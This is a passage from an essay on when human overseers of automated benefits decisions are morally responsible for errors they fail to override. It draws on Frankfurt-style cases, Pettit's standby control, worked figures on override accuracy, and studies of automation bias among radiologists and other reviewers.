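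In the second version, the petrol and matches are in order. Environmentalists have hired a neurologist to monitor the ranger's thoughts and cause a decision against acting if the ranger seriously considers lighting the backfire. The ranger decides not to bother, so the neurologist never steps in. The ranger could not have stopped the fire, yet McIntyre and Fischer now hold the ranger responsible for failing to stop it. McIntyre does so because the ranger would have succeeded after deciding to act and trying. Fischer does so because the neurologist plays no part in the process that actually operated, and because a backfire would have stopped the forest fire.

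A similar case could arise in an office without a neurologist. Suppose a manager watches the caseworker's screen from the next room. If she paused over the file, he would come in and frighten her out of reversing the decision, as he does whenever she pauses. But she wants to go home, so she clicks through without pausing, and he doesn't intervene. On Fischer's account, she is responsible for failing to save the payment, because she didn't click out of fear of the manager.

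### When the override works

Usually the override button works and nobody is waiting to interfere with the caseworker's decision. What she does then affects the outcome, so her responsibility depends on the process that led to her click.

If she reads the file, sees the error and confirms the decision anyway, she has guidance control of her failure to reverse it. She is responsible for that failure and for failing to save the payment. If she reads carefully but nothing in the file reveals the error, the process by which she decides may still respond to reasons, but she could reasonably say that she did not know about the error. Fischer and Ravizza allow that responsibility may also require awareness of what one is doing. If the decision was sound and she left it alone for that reason, she is responsible for leaving it alone, though she had no part in producing it.

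The inattentive caseworker is harder to judge. Suppose she clicks through the afternoon's files without reading them and would click the same way whatever they contained. The button works, she is allowed to use it, and using it would save the payment, so she has regulative control in the thin sense. But the process behind her clicks is not receptive to reasons, so she lacks guidance control of her failure to reverse the faulty decision. On this account, she is therefore not responsible for that failure.

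This result is uncomfortable because it seems to excuse her for paying no attention. One could respond by blaming her for an earlier choice, such as deciding to stop reading files, or by describing the process more broadly. Fischer discusses a case where Sam promises to look after little Freddy, forgets and never turns up. He still holds Sam responsible for not turning up. Under his rule, the relevant process is the one that led to whatever Sam did that evening, which may have been ordinary deliberation.

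Similarly, instead of reversing the decision, the caseworker may be clearing her queue as fast as she can. She may have chosen to work like this for a reason, and might slow down if her manager asked her to take more care. The process responds to reasons if it is described broadly, as her chosen way of working, but not if it is described narrowly, as a habit of clicking. Without a criterion for telling processes apart, Fischer's account does not settle whether a person is responsible in the most common kind of failure. The narrow description seems better for judging a particular decision, because the reasons to reverse it were in a file she did not read.

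### Reasons the overseer could not have recognised

The broad description is open to an objection that Todd and Tognazzini illustrate with Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. Suppose the caseworker would stop clicking if a red warning filled the screen or if she saw her mother's name. She then recognises some reasons in an understandable pattern and acts on them. But at the speed she works, she could never have noticed that the system had counted a pension twice. On this account, she would be responsible for passing over a reason that she could not have recognised.

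One might object that this pattern of recognition is too patchy to be understandable, so neither Tony nor the caseworker has guidance control. Todd and Tognazzini answer that Tony would then also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he recognises perfectly well. The caseworker would likewise escape responsibility for ignoring the red warning.

They consider three repairs. Fischer and Ravizza could claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but people plainly have blind spots. A more modest claim is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others of that type. Someone who sees that he should not break a promise to Jim can presumably see the same about a promise to Jill. But a person could still be blind to a whole type of reason, like the caseworker who catches every mistyped date but cannot see whose earnings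 the system has counted.

Todd and Tognazzini prefer to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This condition is lenient, because she need only recognise that reason in one possible scenario in which the same process operates. A careless caseworker who might have noticed the pension error satisfies it, even if she would usually have missed the error. The condition excuses only those whose way of working could never have revealed the error, including those whose tools concealed it. The duties in Article 14 about understanding a system and interpreting its output therefore bear on blame, because an overseer who cannot see a reason is not responsible for ignoring it.

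### Whether an omission requires the ability to act

On Fischer's 1997 account, a person can be responsible for not doing something she could not have done, such as stopping a fire or saving a payment. Many philosophers who accept Frankfurt's original example hesitate to extend its conclusion to omissions.

The debate has grown around a series of cases, which Swenson (2016) sets out in order in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, beginning with Shark. In Penned-In Sharks, the sharks are in a pen, but an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in. In Frankfurt's own version of Sloth, the child can be saved, but if John had seriously considered helping, he would have felt an irresistible urge not to. The series ends with Hero, in which John saves the child, but an observer would have made him do so if he had seriously considered refusing. Hero has the same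 structure as the story of Black and Jones.

The leading positions differ over where in the series responsibility begins. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, argues that it begins only after Penned-In Sharks. Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, holds John responsible throughout. Neither philosopher discusses oversight, but their verdicts extend naturally to a caseworker who could not have saved the payment and, for reasons of her own, did not try.

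| What would have stopped the caseworker | Fischer and Ravizza (1998) | Clarke | Swenson | Cyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A validation rule would have rejected her reversal (Shark) | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
| The manager would have cancelled her reversal (Penned-In Sharks) | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
| The manager would have frightened her out of deciding to reverse (Frankfurt's Sloth) | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |

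Fischer and Ravizza distinguish the first two rows by their triggering events. The observer did not release the sharks, so Fischer and Ravizza exclude the release from the test, and without it John would have saved the child. The sharks did not notice a swimmer either, but Fischer and Ravizza say that if they had, this would not have initiated anything, because John's own jump would have set it off. Swenson replies that John's jump would also have set off the observer's action.

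Byrd (2007), in *Moral responsibility and omissions*, argues that only a rational agent can be the intervener. As Swenson explains the proposal, we would exclude the observer's choice from the test but not the sharks' behaviour. The caseworker would then be responsible if a manager would have cancelled her reversal, but not if software would have done so. This difference seems irrelevant to her responsibility, since she knew of neither and neither affected what she did. Clarke makes a similar point about a man in a room whose door would lock if he tried to leave. Our judgement of him should not depend on whether a person or a machine would have locked it.

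Clarke's own condition is roughly that someone is responsible for not doing something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. John does not meet this condition in Shark or in Penned-In Sharks. He meets it in Frankfurt's version of Sloth, because the urge would have struck before he formed the intention, and nothing else stood in his way. The condition has an exception for people who are responsible for the obstacle. If I put the sharks in the water yesterday so that nobody could rescue a drowning child, I may be responsible for not rescuing one today.

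The condition also handles a case that Fischer and Ravizza's test gets wrong. In Baited Sharks, the sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have lured them into a pen as soon as John started to swim. John would have succeeded, so he has no excuse. The test excludes the biologist's help because it did not happen, and without that help the sharks would have eaten him. An office equivalent would be a disabled button that a technician would have switched back on as soon as the caseworker tried to use it.

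Clarke also rejects Fischer's rule about what the agent does instead. In one example, I decide not to scratch my itching head, and a mad scientist then makes my arm flail about. I know that he would stop at once if I intended to scratch. I do not control the flailing, but I can still be responsible for not scratching. A caseworker could be in the same position if her software clicked "confirm" for her whenever she left a file alone, and she knew that she could stop it at any time. She would not have chosen to click, but she could still be responsible for failing to reverse the decision.

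Many omissions are mental, such as failing to think about something one promised to think about. Clarke points out that Fischer and Ravizza's categories leave these out. This gap matters for oversight because an inattentive overseer's omission is often a failure to think about intervening, rather than to click a button.

Clarke's account makes it easier to hold the inattentive caseworker responsible than the narrow reading of Fischer's does. Clarke considers two possibilities for someone who forgets to buy milk. The person may be responsible only if some earlier action of his led to the forgetting in an ordinary way. Or he may be responsible directly, provided that nothing untoward made him forget, he still had the power to intend to buy milk, and he would have been able to buy it. On the second possibility, a caseworker whose attention simply wandered could be responsible for letting a faulty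 decision stand, even if she clicked without making a judgement.

However, Clarke's view has an awkward consequence in Swenson's example, where Black would force Jones to vote for candidate A, but only after Jones formed the intention to vote for another candidate. Jones votes for A on his own and so refrains from voting for B. If we accept Frankfurt's verdict, Jones is responsible for voting for A, but Clarke's condition implies that he is not responsible for refraining from voting for B. Swenson finds it implausible to separate the two when Jones knows that by doing one he does the other. Frankfurt's verdict and Clarke's condition would likewise imply that a caseworker who clicks "confirm" while her manager stands ready to cancel any reversal is responsible for confirming but not for failing to reverse.

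Sartorio (2005), in *A new asymmetry between actions and omissions*, gives a reason to treat actions and omissions differently. On this view, responsibility for an action or omission extends to an outcome only if the action or omission causes it, and an action can cause something that would have happened anyway, but an omission cannot. So if the caseworker's confirmation stops the payment, she can be responsible for the loss even though a colleague would have confirmed the decision in her place. If the payment stops unless she objects, and her objection would have failed, she is not responsible for the loss.

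Swenson objects that Sartorio's principle makes too much depend on the method of intervention. It allows John to be responsible if the observer would have changed John's mind, but not if the observer would have struck him dead with lightning. Frankfurt's 1994 reply to Fischer and Ravizza contains another difficult example. Stanley deliberately sits still for five minutes, alone in a room, while someone stands ready to stop him from moving. Frankfurt holds him responsible for the fact that nothing moved in the room, even though nothing would have moved whatever he tried.

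McIntyre offers another argument against Fischer. A guest at a dinner of the New York Entomological Society declines fried crickets because they don't appeal to her. To accept, she would have had to look at them more closely, and she would then have been too revolted to eat any. McIntyre thinks it implausible that she is responsible for not eating them. Fischer replies that the revulsion played no part in her decision. The same disagreement would arise over a caseworker who is too afraid of her manager ever to reverse a decision, but who confirms this one out of laziness before the fear can arise.

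Swenson argues that no step from Shark to Hero makes a difference to responsibility. In every case, something makes the outcome inevitable without helping to bring it about. If John is not responsible in Shark, then he is not responsible in Hero either, and Frankfurt's original example loses its force. Swenson grants that one could argue in reverse, from responsibility in Hero to responsibility in Shark, but trusts the verdict on Shark more, partly because that case is more realistic. Swenson also finds it unsettling to ask what Jones should have done instead.

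Cyr reverses the argument, reasoning that if John deserves praise in Hero, he is also responsible in Shark. The sharks had nothing to do with his staying on the beach, so it would be disingenuous of him to cite them as an excuse to the child's parent. Cyr contrasts him with a bank customer who stands next to an emergency button during a robbery but does not press it because the robbers are pointing guns at everyone. The customer's inability explains his inaction, so it excuses him. A caseworker could plead the same excuse if she confirms decisions because her manager has forbidden reversals, but not if she never thought of trying to reverse one, even though she would have been refused.

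Few philosophers share Cyr's verdict on Shark, although Cyr notes that Cova (2017) found people's intuitions about it to be quite mixed. According to Cyr, Fischer has changed his position again and since 2017 has held that responsibility for complex omissions requires the freedom to do otherwise, while responsibility for actions and bodily omissions does not. In *Why there are no Frankfurt‐style omission cases*, Metz (2024) reports significant disagreement about omissions even among philosophers who accept Frankfurt's examples of actions.

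The disagreement has little practical effect for most overseers, because it concerns people who chose not to act when an obstacle they hadn't noticed would have stopped them. If the button worked and there was no other obstacle, the overseer had the required ability. If a hidden obstacle would have prevented a reversal, most of these accounts still allow us to blame the caseworker for not trying.

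### What counts as being able to override

Philosophers who think responsibility for not acting requires the ability to act give the legal power to override more weight than Fischer did in 1997. On their view, an overseer who could not have reversed an output is not responsible for failing to reverse it, except perhaps where she created the obstacle herself. Article 14 would then secure a necessary condition of responsibility by requiring a working override. But an overseer with the legal or technical power to intervene may still have been unable to reverse the output at the time.

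Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines Jacinta, who is travelling in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Flickering sunlight delays the sensors, and the car then prompts Jacinta to take over. She has the authority and the controls to do so, but not enough time, and the car hits the child. Under Clarke's condition, she is not responsible for failing to avoid the child, because she could not have done so even if she had intended to. The same is true of a caseworker who cannot reverse a decision without a second signature that never arrives in time.

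Clarke also requires that the person have the power to form the intention. This could exclude an overseer whose screen shows only the number of decisions waiting, because she cannot intend to reverse a decision she does not know about. But the requirement demands little understanding, since a caseworker who cannot tell a faulty decision from a sound one can still reverse either if she intends to. Clarke leaves what the caseworker knows, or ought to know, to a possible further condition. So even for philosophers who require ability, a working override button does not make her responsible for an error she had no way of recognising.

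It can also be hard to find out whether the caseworker could have saved the payment. According to *Omissions, Moral Luck, and Minding the Epistemic Gap*, holding people responsible for omissions requires us to bridge a gap in our knowledge that does not arise for actions, and we often fail to bridge it. The agency's log may show that the caseworker clicked "confirm" at 4.52 on Thursday afternoon, but anyone who blames her for failing to save the payment must also find out whether a reversal would have gone through then.

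## Whether a power that is rarely used can still be control

A good overseer usually has nothing to correct. If the benefits system decides 95 files in 100 correctly, a caseworker who does her job perfectly will leave those 95 alone, and with a better system she might go days without reversing a decision. The agency could still say that she is in control, because she would step in if a decision were wrong. This is the strongest defence of override duties, and it does not depend on her ever having changed a decision.

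### The rider and the horse

A rider lets the reins hang loose and leaves the horse to choose the path. She does nothing while it goes where she wants, but she would pull it back if it turned towards a ditch. Most people would say she controls where the horse goes, even on a ride when she never touches the reins. The example comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reports it alongside another of Pettit's, in which a doorkeeper leaves every door open but could shut any of them.

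Pettit calls control without actual intervention virtual control, or standby control. The idea is connected with a problem for rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by what people stand to gain, even though people often act from habit without calculating anything. Pettit (2000) argues that the theory can cover social patterns in general only if explaining a pattern's resilience is a legitimate kind of explanation. Self-interest can explain why a habit lasts, even if it did not produce the habit, provided that people would drop the habit once it went too far against their interests.

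Pettit applies the same idea to politics, writing in a handout for a keynote lecture that citizens can control what a government does "on an active or standby basis" (Pettit 2024). As Simpson presents the theory, the people control the government by being disposed to resist it, through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution. A government anxious not to provoke them may behave so well that they seldom have to resist. A defender of Article 14 can argue that the caseworker controls the benefits system in the same way.

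### How reliable the readiness must be

In Simpson's account, however, the horse and the doors illustrate domination, which differs from control. People are dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak at election time. She speaks as she wishes, but only because the employer permits it, so the employer ultimately decides whether she can speak.

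A person can dominate others simply by having the power to interfere with them at will, however unlikely they are to use it. But the defence of override duties requires an overseer who is reliably ready to intervene when something is wrong. A caseworker who could reverse any decision but would never notice an error has power over the claimants, but no control over whether the system treats them correctly.

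Simpson's objection to Pettit helps show why the possibility of intervening is not enough for control. Simpson imagines three benevolent masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with a slave alone, though any two could do it together. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, and that everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, so nobody can have freedom as Pettit defines it. Whether or not this is right about freedom, it would be absurd to say that people control a system just because they could join together to stop it. Any two clerks could probably agree to unplug the agency's server, but that does not give them control over its decisions.

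Simpson also discusses a test that the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested, without endorsing it, for whether one person is under another's power. We imagine that someone wants to interfere, hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including what other people want, and ask whether the interference happens. The caseworker passes this test if a payment would continue when she wanted it to, even if her manager remained unwilling to countersign. If the payment would stop anyway, she cannot reverse the decision on her own, even if her job description gives her that power. If she passes, she has regulative control in the thin sense. Standby control also requires that she would want to reverse the decision if it were wrong.

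She must also know about the power. Pettit holds that people who are unaware of their means to interfere do not, strictly speaking, have the power to interfere. On this view, a caseworker whom nobody has told about the "reverse" button lacks the power to reverse. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) also argues that officials who would put their position at risk by not imposing a law do not impose it voluntarily, so they lack the power to interfere at will. By that standard, a caseworker who would lose her job over a reversal lacks the power to reverse at will.

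Standby control therefore combines a working override with dependable reasons-responsiveness. Black is an example, since he waits for a twitch in Jones's face and would certainly act on it. Standby control requires more reactivity than guidance control does. Fischer and Ravizza require very little for guidance control, but an overseer who acted on only one in a thousand of the errors they recognised would be useless on standby.

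If the defence of standby control succeeds, it shows only that the caseworker controls whether the system's errors stand, not that she directs its outputs.

Disuse alone does not show whether an overseer has standby control. Suppose a system errs at random in 1 of every 1,000 decisions. The chance that 1,000 decisions in a row contain no error is about 37%. In such a run, a perfect overseer would confirm every decision, and so would someone who never read the files. The two differ only in what they would do with a faulty decision, so an agency might plant known errors to test overseers.

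### Two overseers with the same override rate

An override rate well above zero does not show whether an overseer is overriding the right decisions, though it may look like evidence that she is paying attention. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about whether to stop or continue a benefit and gets 500 wrong, so that it is 95% accurate without an overseer. Because each decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one.

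Overseer A overrides 400 of the errors and 100 correct decisions. She misses 100 errors and introduces 100 new ones, which leaves 200 wrong decisions and an accuracy of 98%. Overseer B overrides 500 decisions at random. On average, only 25 of these were wrong, since 5% of all the decisions were. B misses the other 475 errors and introduces 475 new ones, which leaves 950 wrong decisions and an accuracy of about 90.5%. Both have an override rate of 5%, but A reduces the number of wrong decisions by more than half, while B almost doubles it.

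In yes-or-no decisions, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Eighty percent of A's overrides are right, compared with 5% of B's. With more than two options, the requirement is stricter, because an overseer can correctly reject an output and then replace it with another wrong one.

The agency's logs don't record what share of overrides are right or how many errors the overseer missed. Someone would have to establish the correct answer in each overridden case to find the first figure, and check a sample of the decisions she confirmed to estimate the second.

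### When the system is almost always right

Suppose that a better system makes only 10 errors in 10,000 decisions. Overseer C catches 80% of errors, as A does, and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. She overrides about 108 decisions, of which 8 are errors and about 100 are correct. This leaves 2 of the system's errors and adds about 100 new ones, so accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 99%.

| Overseer | System's errors in 10,000 | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Override rate | Accuracy without her | Accuracy with her |
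|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 5% | 95% | 98% |
| B | 500 | about 25 | about 475 | 5% | 95% | about 90.5% |
| C | 10 | 8 | about 100 | about 1.1% | 99.9% | about 99% |

C is a reasonably good judge of files. If she oversaw the system with 500 errors, she would catch 400 of them, wrongly reject 95 correct decisions and raise accuracy to about 98%, slightly higher than A does. Her judgement does harm on the better system because that system makes few errors for her to catch and many correct decisions for her to wrongly reject.

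Her overrides improve accuracy only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors she catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects. With C's figures, the system must err in more than about 1.2% of its decisions. She would have to reject fewer than one correct output in about 1,250 to improve accuracy on the system with 10 errors.

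Accuracy, however, treats all mistakes as equally bad. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, C is still worth having if the average mistake she prevents is more than about twelve and a half times as serious as the average mistake she makes. This might be true if she saves families from losing their only income and her own mistakes only delay a correct decision by a week. It is unlikely if her mistakes are the same kind as the system's.

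Overseers of very reliable systems should therefore override rarely and only on strong evidence. If an agency told its caseworkers to override 1% of outputs to show that they were paying attention, they would make 100 overrides in 10,000 decisions, and at least 90 of those overrides would be wrong.

One way to make overriding harder is to require a second overseer to agree. If she were as skilled as C and judged independently, about six of the eight correct overrides would still go through, but only about one of the hundred wrong ones, so accuracy would rise to about 99.95%. In practice, two caseworkers with the same training would probably make some of the same mistakes. The requirement also means that neither caseworker can reverse a decision alone, so a rule that makes oversight more accurate can reduce the individual overseer's control.

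People can also oversee a system's overall performance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they examine how the system performs over many tasks and redesign or retrain it. If all ten errors in 10,000 decisions came from one rule about pensions, correcting the rule would help more than catching eight of the errors.

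### What an override is for if nobody is to blame

Advocates of override powers have reasons that do not depend on holding the overseer responsible, such as safety. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the debate about machines and blame has missed a more important problem, which they call a control gap. A machine has a control gap if it can cause things to happen but lacks the moral control (Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control") that it ought to have or at least imitate. Control gaps expose people to unacceptable risks whether or not anyone is to blame for the harm, so there is a duty to close them.

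An override may help to close the gap in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues report that many people see human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. If a faulty update stopped every pension payment in a city, a caseworker who often misses double-counted pensions would still notice, and she could halt the system with a stop button. Her poor record on ordinary files is therefore weak evidence of how useful she would be in a disaster this obvious.

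But she would probably not notice if the system slowly became harsher towards claimants from one district, because no single file would look wrong. The safety argument fails for disasters of this kind if she judges files badly. An agency that relies on her may also neglect other precautions. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list safety engineering and social control among the other ways to close a control gap. Their argument implies that the agency must use such methods if the overseer cannot close the gap.

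An override also gives people who object to a decision someone who can change it. This reason for having an override depends less on good oversight, because the caseworker no longer has to find the errors by herself. Suppose 100 people contest decisions by the system that made 10 errors, and 8 of these people are right. If overseer C reviews only these cases, with the same skills as before, she corrects about six errors and wrongly changes about one decision. The total number of errors falls from 10 to between four and five, whereas it rose to about 102 when she reviewed all 10,000 files.

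The objections help because they raise the share of errors among the files she sees from 0.1% to 8%, well above the 1.2% at which she becomes useful. She might be more easily misled by a claimant than by a file, but even if she gave way to one mistaken objection in 15, she would still correct slightly more decisions than she spoiled. People who never object, perhaps because they do not know they can, do not benefit. An objection also cannot lead to a correction unless the official who hears it has the power to reverse the decision.

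Deterrence depends more on how people use the power. The threat of being overruled might deter the company that sells a benefits system and the agency that runs it, though not the system itself, if reversals cost them money or embarrass them. Because deterrence works through their expectations, a reputation for vigilance could deter them for a while even if the overseers had stopped reading files. Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". But the reputation will not last if everyone in the office knows that nobody reverses decisions.

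Overrides encourage a provider to reduce errors only if they are visible and become less frequent as errors do. B overrides 5% of decisions however good the system is, so a provider who halved its errors would face as many reversals as before. A overrides mainly errors, so the same improvement would lead to fewer reversals.

Finally, some people think it wrong to live under a process that no human can stop, even if it decides well. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do everything its citizens might wish. Pettit doubts that any robot could keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. Even if one could, citizens would need some way to question its rule and decide whether to keep it. Without that, later generations would be subject to the will of the people who installed it.

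Pettit therefore objects to the power of those people, not to the robot's. On his account, a machine that cannot understand what a choice is cannot dominate anyone, even if it is an agent in a simpler sense, like a household robot that tidies the furniture. His objection applies even when the results are good. He imagines a committee whose decisions are always acceptable to everyone by shared standards, and argues that it still dominates the citizens as long as nothing forces it to decide that way.

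This argument does not rest on the quality of decisions, so overseers' bad use of their power does not weaken it. But it only weakly supports the caseworker's button. If she can reverse decisions as she pleases, claimants depend on her goodwill as well as on the system, and they have reason to ingratiate themselves with her, which Simpson considers a sign that someone is not free.

Pettit argues that power does not dominate people if it operates on their terms. Suppose someone who wants to curb her impulsive weekend trips abroad gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. If she asks for it on a Friday evening and he refuses, he interferes with her plans without dominating her. Citizens cannot each set their own terms for a state, so Pettit requires that they share equally in controlling it. A parliament that could withdraw the benefits system and answered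 to the people living under it would come closer to meeting this requirement than a caseworker with a button, even if she used it well.

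## Noticing that the system is wrong

An overseer can correct only the errors she notices, whatever power the law gives her. To notice one, she must compare the system's output with something else, such as the claimant's file, a call to an employer or her own knowledge of the rules. This comparison tests her receptivity in practice, because signs that an output is wrong are her reasons to override it.

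Suppose the benefits system stops a claimant's payments because it has counted his pension twice. The caseworker would see both entries if she read the file, but she doesn't read it. With another claimant, the system has added a stranger's earnings. The caseworker reads the whole file, but it gives only a total, so she lacks the information she needs. A third claimant is a gardener who earns most of his money in summer. The system treats his July income as typical, and the caseworker makes the same mistake, even though she has read the file and has the information she needs.

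Many experiments record only that someone accepted a wrong output, which could have happened in any of these ways. The person may also have noticed the error and accepted the output anyway, which would be a failure of reactivity.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people detect a target, such as a tumour on a scan. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity from her threshold. Sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her threshold is how much evidence she needs before she calls an output wrong.

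Both follow from two rates. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that she calls wrong, and *F* is the share of right outputs that she calls wrong. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The formulas are:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

An overseer whose sensitivity is 0 is as likely to reject a correct output as a wrong one. If her threshold is above 0, she is reluctant to call an output wrong.

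Overseer C, who catches 80% of errors and rejects 1% of correct decisions, has a sensitivity of about 3.2 and a threshold of about 0.7. Overseer B, who overrides decisions at random, has a sensitivity of 0, so B is not receptive to the reasons in the files. If C lowered her threshold to 0 without becoming a better judge of files, she would catch about 94% of errors but reject about 6% of correct decisions. Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious can therefore lead them to catch more errors without making them any better at distinguishing errors from correct decisions.

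*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted people, they followed its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 0.4. They resisted 80% of the wrong advice, but much of that success came from a general reluctance to change their minds rather than from detecting errors.

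### Failing to look

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Early experiments, including those of Skitka and colleagues (1999), distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the aid did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, they traced automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot on their minds.

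Among people who oversee AI systems, researchers have studied radiologists most closely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

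Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, but we can't tell how much, because the radiologists did not rate any mammograms without a suggestion. Still, they accepted many wrong ratings even though they could see the mammograms and were free to disagree.

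In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme to find out whether readers stop looking when they have an AI system. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cancer cases that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

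Their eyes settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. A drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers, though we can't tell from an average over the whole image whether they looked at the tumour. Some readers probably did look at it and judged it harmless because the system had not marked it. If so, attention is only part of the problem, and the caseworker could read every line of a file and still notice less in it because the system has already decided.

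The readers did not simply follow the system either. It had wrongly marked 14 healthy cases, and readers who deferred to it should have raised more false alarms on these, but they raised fewer. The share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. They seem to have needed more evidence to call anything suspicious, whether or not the system had marked it. The AI may have caused this, or they may have been more cautious because they were reading the cases for a second time.

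Directing attention can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the system marks the right places, but if it misses a cancer, radiologists spend less time looking at the area that contains it.

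Marking more places would not be a simple remedy, because it could slow readers down. The NHS readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

People also fail to look when checking is easy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The participants thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. Anyone who compared a suggestion with the table could see whether it was right.

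Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not have to. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. However, the extra work began only after a participant flagged an error, so some may have noticed errors and not flagged them to avoid the work. A caseworker who must write a justification every time she overrides the system has the same incentive, and her agency could not tell from its logs whether she had missed an error or ignored it.

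### Looking without the information

Designers often try to supply missing information by having the system explain its output. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people who cannot check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

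Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy figures Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
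|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | about 53% | about 0.2 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | about 52% | about 0.3 |
| The full reasoning | 76% | about 55% | about 0.6 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% | about 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% | about 0.5 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw no explanation could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing an argument for the answer made participants accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments both for and against the answer improved participants' ability to tell the two apart. The figures don't clearly support this, because participants who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as those who saw both arguments. The main difference was that those who saw the full reasoning were readier to accept any answer.

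Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between accepting 53% and 47% of them could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, showing an overseer the case against an output would help her catch errors, even if it did not make her a better judge. But she would also accept fewer right answers than she would after reading the full reasoning.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit with questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it in 62.5% of cases where it was right, and recovered from its error in 27.5% of cases where it was wrong. With explanations written by a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. A change only in how readily participants agreed with the AI should raise one figure and lower the other, so these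 participants became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The difference probably lies in how easily people could check the answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an output is easier than doing the task alone. A law-school question usually contains everything needed to test the reasoning, whereas a physics problem requires knowledge that the high-school graduates lacked. By this reasoning, telling the caseworker only that the claimant's income is above the limit would not help her, but listing each payment the system counted would, because she could compare the list with the file. Even on the law-school questions, however, participants failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

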